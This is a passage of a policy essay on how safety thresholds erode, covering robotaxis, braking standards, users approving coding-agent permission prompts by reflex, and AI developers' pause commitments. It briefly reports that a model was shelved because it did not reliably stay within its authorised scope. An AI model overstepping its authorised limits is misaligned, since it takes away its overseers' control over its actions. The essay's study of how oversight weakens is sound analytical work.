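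Waymo said it finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date, and in November 2026 it opened a review of whether the fix had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the review is not a finding against Waymo and that the total number of incidents is not public. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Its recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

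The later incidents show that the update didn't completely solve the problem, but not that the rate went up, because the fleet may have grown and schools may have watched more closely. NHTSA also hasn't established the cause, so we can't attribute the incidents to the more assertive driving. Waymo could test this by running its software from before and after that change through the same staged encounters with school buses.

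### When people stop reading the warnings

A threshold can lose its effect without anyone changing it. Hospital bedside monitors sound so many needless alarms that staff respond more slowly, turn down the volume or silence them. Clinicians call this alarm fatigue. The monitor still sounds at the same heart rate, but nurses no longer reliably come.

People who use AI coding agents may respond in a similar way. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for permission before acting, though users could let it proceed automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

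This isn't necessarily erosion. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned to watch the work and step in when something looked wrong, which can be a better use of their attention than approving every command. But an interruption may come too late if the agent has already deleted the files. Anthropic also notes that some users may have been changing a default they never wanted.

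Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence of fatigue. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which could be reasonable if nearly all the commands were safe. So Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

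The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it used the results to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated check. Even so, a fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain if people read each prompt carefully.

A company that monitors only its stop rate would miss this. If an agent stops before 90% of dangerous commands and its user rejects 17% of those, together they prevent about 15% of dangerous commands. If the user rejects only 5%, they prevent fewer than 5%, although the agent stops just as often. The company therefore also needs to measure how often users reject dangerous commands, for example by occasionally inserting a harmless test prompt that looks dangerous.

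### When a company's caution depends on its rivals

The expense of stopping can also lead an AI developer to weaken its promises about when it will pause or hold back a model. This is a looser parallel, because these promises apply to a whole company and don't use an uncertainty score.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

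OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. The company promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

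Both arguments have some force, because stopping achieves less if someone else does the same harmful thing anyway. But a company can use them to loosen its rules without new evidence that its own model is safe. If several developers have such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down if the company applied them strictly.

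Companies do sometimes hold back a model despite competitive pressure. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. One shelved release doesn't show what the company will do next time.

### A procedure for approving a looser threshold

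The delivery company can make erosion visible by requiring the same evidence for every change. The procedure needs four parts.

1. **A fixed set of hazard tests.** The company stages 200 hazards, records the robot's scores and keeps the set away from the engineers who tune the system. It can add new hazards after an incident, but it should report the original set separately so that results stay comparable over the years.
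2. **A catch rate beside every false-stop rate.** Nobody may present one figure without the other, and both should appear next to the figures for the original threshold as well as the current one.
3. **A named approver.** One person signs the change and writes down the reason, including how many stops they consider as bad as one missed hazard. Their pay shouldn't depend on how many parcels arrive on time.
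4. **A condition for reversal.** The company decides before the change what result would bring the old threshold back, and who will check.

In the example with three halvings, the first request would state that false stops fall from 10% to 5% and hazards caught fall from 153 to 128 out of 200. The company can calculate this from the recorded scores without staging anything again. It can also list the 25 additional hazards that the robot would miss. If 20 of them are trenches, the company might loosen the threshold everywhere except near roadworks, or add a separate trench detector.

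The comparison with the original threshold matters because each step looks modest by itself. The third request would lower the number of hazards caught from 103 to 81, a smaller drop than the first, but the robot would then catch little more than half of the original 153. The company could also set a minimum, such as 120 out of 200, below which no single approver can go. A single approver could then grant the first request but not the other two.

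The same record makes justified loosening easier. Suppose engineers improve the world model so that it predicts red brick better, and the system can now run at a 5% false-stop rate while still catching 155 of the 200 hazards. The approver can agree at once, because the company has improved the coverage–risk curve instead of just moving along it. A change that lowers the catch rate can also be justified, but the company has to show evidence that its stops cause more harm than it had thought.

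The reversal condition shouldn't depend only on accidents, since most quarters will pass without one even at a dangerous setting. Uber had made 50,000 earlier trips along the Tempe route. Even if none had killed anyone, by the 3/n rule they would have shown only that the risk of a death was below about one in 17,000 trips. The robot's company could restore the old threshold if the robot misses any hazard in service or catches fewer than 60% of a fresh set of staged hazards. Each loosening could expire after six months unless the approver renews it based on new results. The company should repeat the tests after any update to the model.

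Many serious hazards are predictable enough to stage in a test. Uber's operators had encountered people crossing the road away from crosswalks, and their training covered it. Moving a dummy across the road while nobody touched the controls would have shown what the car did when both the software and the operator failed to act.

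## Holding the threshold in place from outside the company

The delivery company's approval procedure lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. If a rival's robots stop less often and deliver faster, managers may decide they have to drop it. An external floor is a minimum level of caution that a law, licence, audit or court imposes on every company, so that a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one.

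### Why two careful firms both loosen

In an invented example, two delivery firms run equally cautious robots. A firm that loosens its threshold alone wins 3 units of business from the other and pays 1 in expected accident costs. If both loosen their thresholds, neither wins business from the other, but each still pays that 1. The table shows the result for one firm.

| | Rival stays strict | Rival loosens |
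|---|---|---|
| Firm stays strict | 0 | −3 |
| Firm loosens | +2 | −1 |

Each firm is 2 units better off if it loosens, whatever its rival does. Both therefore loosen and end up at −1, although both would have had 0 if neither had loosened. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table omits the rest of the harm, which falls on pedestrians.

An expected penalty above 2 removes the gain from loosening. If a regulator has a 10% chance of detecting it, the fine must exceed 20. If the law caps fines at 10, the chance of detection must exceed 20%. Both firms would be better off under an enforced floor than if they both loosened, which may be why companies sometimes ask for binding rules.

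Charging a firm for the harm it does to the public isn't always enough. Suppose loosening the threshold won a firm 8 units of business instead of 3 and did 5 units of harm to the public. A firm that paid for all 5 would still come out 2 ahead, even though it had only taken the 8 units from its rival.

### What a floor can measure

A legal minimum for caution has to apply to something outsiders can check, rather than to a robot's uncertainty score. Two robots with different world models produce different scores, so a limit of 0.7 might stop one at every hedge and never stop the other. The limit would also lose its meaning whenever a firm retrained its model.

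| Kind of floor | What it measures | How a company can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance test | Behaviour in staged situations | Tune the system to the test |
| Disclosure | Events that the company counts and reports | Define the events narrowly, or claim confidentiality |
| Licence | Whether the regulator was satisfied when it decided | Cooperate until the licence arrives |
| Audit | Whether the company follows a given standard | Get the standard loosened, or choose a lenient auditor |
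| Liability | Harm that victims can trace to the company | Dispute the cause, or settle in private |

Car safety in the United States gives some evidence of what voluntary promises and published ratings can achieve. In 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the market promised to make low-speed automatic emergency braking standard by September 2022. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), about 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 had such a system. But the promise didn't cover speeds above 25 mph, where the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen.

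NHTSA also rates new cars for buyers, and about 65% of them met the braking tests in that programme. Two earlier technologies, stability control and rear visibility, reached only about 70% of vehicles while they were in the programme. The agency doubted that ratings would work as well for pedestrian braking, because it protects people outside the car. A delivery robot's caution is a weak selling point for the same reason, since the customer who chooses the firm is rarely the person its robot might hit.

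Requiring a licence gives a regulator more power over a company, but mostly before the licence is granted. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) reports that driverless-car companies have worked most closely with local agencies while a permit decision was pending. Licences that must be renewed often would maintain some of that pressure.

Liability doesn't require anyone to predict the hazard. In the two-firm example, courts could remove the gain from loosening the threshold by making a firm pay more than 3, instead of 1, for the resulting accidents. Liability works poorly when the harm is hard to trace. If a stalled car delays an ambulance, the patient may never be able to prove that the delay made the injury worse.

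### A braking rule that tests for both errors

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, or FMVSS 127, tests for both missed stops and false stops. It covers automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver hasn't braked, or hasn't braked hard enough. Congress ordered a rule of this kind in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks. A vehicle must pass three sorts of track test:

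- **Vehicle ahead.** At speeds up to 62 mph, it must not touch a test vehicle that is stationary, slower or braking.
- **Pedestrian.** It must not touch a mannequin, in daylight or in the dark.
- **False activation.** It drives over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars, both at 50 mph. Automatic braking must not add more than 0.25 g of deceleration in either test.

Cars must also brake automatically for other vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, although NHTSA doesn't test at 90. For some tests the rule gives a range of conditions. When the car in front brakes, for example, the gap can be anything from 12 to 40 metres, so a carmaker can't tune its system to a single distance.

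The tests for needless braking are much weaker than the tests for missed braking. A car that brakes falsely at one overpass in 1,000 could pass both false-activation tests every time, because neither involves an overpass. Even a test with an overpass would need about 3,000 runs without false braking to rule out such a rate. In November 2024, NHTSA answered carmakers' petitions in a second notice with the same title as the rule. It conceded that the two tests are not comprehensive and said it would handle other false braking through defect investigations and recalls.

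A recall is based on what happens in real traffic, and NHTSA says a carmaker can't escape one by arguing that it was trying to meet the standard. But investigations can be slow. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the agency began investigating false braking in certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023. There were 18 complaints, and some of the trucks had come to a complete stop in a traffic lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026.

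### What the carmakers object to

The main objection to the ban on contact is that it will cause more false braking. To avoid any contact at high speed, a car has to brake early, when what will happen is less certain. Toyota argued that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do, and Volkswagen argued that a pedestrian may step out of the way. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, simulated a test in which a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction. The car had 0.35 seconds to respond, and the group said a human driver behind it could not react that fast. Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at low speeds, for example up to 6 mph.

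NHTSA refused. It calculated that allowing such contact with pedestrians would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 moderate ones, 3 serious ones and 1 death each year. It called the warnings of more false braking speculative because the carmakers had supplied no data on the size of the increase.

NHTSA had no such data either. Its analysis assumed that cars built to the new standard would brake falsely as often as current ones. That assumption is optimistic, because a car with the same sensors and software can usually avoid more crashes only by braking on weaker evidence. It holds only if carmakers improve their sensors or software, which NHTSA wants the rule to make them do.

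Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that NHTSA earlier estimated a cost of $354 million a year and net benefits of $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes. Extra false braking would have to cause at least $5.82 billion of harm to cancel those benefits. That seems unlikely, but a count of false braking in cars already on the road would be better evidence than the size of the estimated benefits.

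Carmakers also asked for several attempts at each test, such as a pass for avoiding contact in 5 runs out of 7. A car that hit the mannequin in one run out of five would pass that test about 85% of the time. But a car that avoids contact in 99% of runs has only about a 60% chance of completing 50 runs without contact. A carmaker therefore needs a wide safety margin, and the easiest way to get one is to make the brakes more sensitive. NHTSA kept the stricter rule. A compromise might be to allow a repeat run but require a much higher success rate over more runs, which would make testing more expensive.

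### The deadline moves

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court to review the rule in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month at the request of the new administration's transportation department, and it was still on hold in April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

The rule's deadline for most carmakers is 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. The headline of the agency's release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests incorrectly that the change is already final.

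NHTSA now says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model-year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Two years earlier, the agency was more hopeful, citing Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tests at 43 mph in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target in every run rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. The new results support the carmakers' claim that 2029 was too early, though the release gives no figures. They don't settle the argument about false braking, and NHTSA has asked for data on it.

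NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year. By that estimate, a two-year delay would lead to more than 700 preventable deaths if carmakers could have met the 2029 deadline. If they couldn't have, the number would be smaller, and keeping the deadline might have forced some models off the market. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary, and especially confusing because the government is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

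A regulator can evidently loosen a minimum threshold too, but NHTSA had to publish its reasons and invite objections first, which a company changing its own threshold doesn't have to do.

### How regulators reacted to stopped robotaxis

A driverless taxi stopped in the middle of a junction would have scored perfectly under a minimum standard that counted only failures to stop when necessary. After the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan, regulators pressed for fewer and shorter stops.

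China's response was reportedly the strictest. In late April 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the country had suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles after the Wuhan stoppage. A freeze like this hurts any company that wants to expand, so it gives the whole industry a reason to prevent another stoppage. But because it also punishes companies whose cars never stopped, each company has less reason to build a better fallback than its rivals.

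In the United States, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars on 8 July about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. It described both kinds of error, with some cars driving into active emergency scenes or failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones, and others blocking ambulances and firefighters. NHTSA rejected the excuse that these situations were rare and called the failure a "functional insufficiency". It asked the companies to meet with it by the end of the month and present their solutions.

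The letter set no limit on how often or how long a car may block a road. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* reported a week later that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the problem, and that it was unclear how the agency would punish a company. Human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the release that accompanied the letter, says the agency has begun developing performance standards for driverless cars and drafting its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. Waymo's recall in November dealt partly with junctions where a person directs traffic, which is close to the problem described in the letter, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letter prompted the recall.

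In California, a 2024 law, AB 1777, and the state regulations that followed require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Companies must also direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official message.

An incident during the San Francisco blackout shows what such limits could change. At 5:32 p.m., dispatchers messaged driverless-car companies to keep their cars away from a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car then blocked a fire unit heading to the fire. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the message.

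A company could meet the 30-second limit by hiring people who answer promptly but can't move a car. The time until the road is clear would be a better measure, but it needs to be paired with a test for cars that fail to stop when they should, because a company could also keep roads clear by letting its cars drive through emergency scenes.

### The dispute over stoppage data

A city or court can't enforce a limit on stops without knowing how many there were. Waymo's public figures for the blackout don't show how long each stop lasted or where it happened. California's public utilities commission receives more detailed reports, but in February 2026 SFMTA told the commission that the city can't see them because Waymo claims they are confidential.

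The city wants to compare the stops with the locations of fire stations, transit routes and the company's own depots, and use the results in its disaster plans. It asked the commission to reject confidentiality claims for stops on public roads and to draw up a list of data presumed public. It also warned that ride-hailing companies have fought over similar claims for more than a decade.

A company has some reasons to keep data about its stops secret. A full record would show rivals where its fleet is busiest and perhaps where its software performs poorly. Waymo has also said that experts have to review the stops manually to evaluate them. But anyone on the pavement can see a stopped car, and the city has offered to review the data jointly. The commission could publish the time, place and length of each stop and keep the sensor recordings and software diagnoses confidential. This would give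 the city most of what it needs for planning and still protect most of what a rival could copy.

Better data also make penalties more effective by raising the chance of detection. In the two-firm example, raising that chance from 10% to 50% lowers the amount the fine must exceed from 20 to 4. But the definition of a stop needs care. If only stops longer than two minutes count, a car that creeps forward a metre every 90 seconds could block a street all evening without appearing in the record.

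### Rules for frontier AI developers

For developers of the most capable AI models, the comparable question is how dangerous a model has to be before the company must hold it back. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a fixed number to determine which models fall under the strictest duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify a test score above which the developer must stop, and its accompanying code of practice leaves companies to define their own levels of acceptable risk.

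The European Commission can still act when it thinks a company's level is too loose. From August 2026, the Act lets it demand safety measures, restrict a model or have it withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the chance of detection is 10%, a 3% fine is an expected penalty of only 0.3% of turnover. A leading developer could easily gain more than that by releasing a model a few months early. The power to have a model withdrawn is therefore probably the stronger deterrent, if the Commission is willing to use it.

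Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An audit makes it harder for a company to ignore its written policy unnoticed. But if the auditor checks only whether the company followed that policy, the company can loosen the policy first and still pass. An audit holds a threshold in place only if the law sets the threshold, or at least requires the auditor to report every change to it.

In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that finds its own threshold too expensive can drop it without breaking the law. The carmakers' 2016 promise suggests that an accord can quickly spread a practice that companies were already moving towards, but that they will agree to a level they can easily reach. Carmakers also had a shared test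 to meet, whereas AI developers have no equivalent for most of the dangers they worry about, so even a willing legislature would find it hard to choose a numerical threshold.

### The case against fixed floors

Critics argue that a number in a law is soon out of date. Congress ordered FMVSS 127 in November 2021, and carmakers may not have to comply until September 2031, while AI developers release new models every few months. A floor lasts longer if it describes an outcome, such as not hitting a pedestrian, because that goal stays the same when the sensors and software change. Describing an outcome helps less with frontier models, because researchers still disagree about which outcomes to test. A regulator can also set the number in a rule that expires unless renewed, rather than in the law itself.

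A floor can also keep useful systems off the road. NHTSA is concerned that some vehicles might fail FMVSS 127 and become illegal to sell. A delivery robot that has to pass a strict hazard test may stop so often that a town goes back to vans, which could injure more people. The regulator should therefore compare the robot with what people would use instead. It should also limit both false stops and missed stops. If no robot can meet both limits, the regulator has to decide which error to tolerate and explain why.

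Large companies may also push for a floor that keeps out competitors, such as one that requires an expensive sensor they already use. That didn't happen with FMVSS 127, which the large carmakers fought. The rule doesn't prescribe a sensor or when the brakes must start, and the vehicle that did best in NHTSA's tests sold for less than the market average. Small manufacturers still have a harder time meeting the rule. Glickenhaus, which makes very few cars, asked for more flexibility. NHTSA had already given small manufacturers an extra year, and it refused to go further because they can buy braking systems from suppliers.

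Caution in new situations is harder to regulate than braking, because once a test is published, companies can train for it and its situations are no longer new. US vehicle standards must be objective, so carmakers need to know in advance how NHTSA will test. The ranges of speed and distance in FMVSS 127 offer a partial solution. A regulator could publish the kinds of scene it will use, such as unfamiliar surfaces with and without a hazard, and the pass mark for each kind, then choose the actual scenes at random on the day of the test and replace them after each round. A company could still train its robots on thousands of surfaces, but that would also make them better at telling harmless surfaces from dangerous ones.
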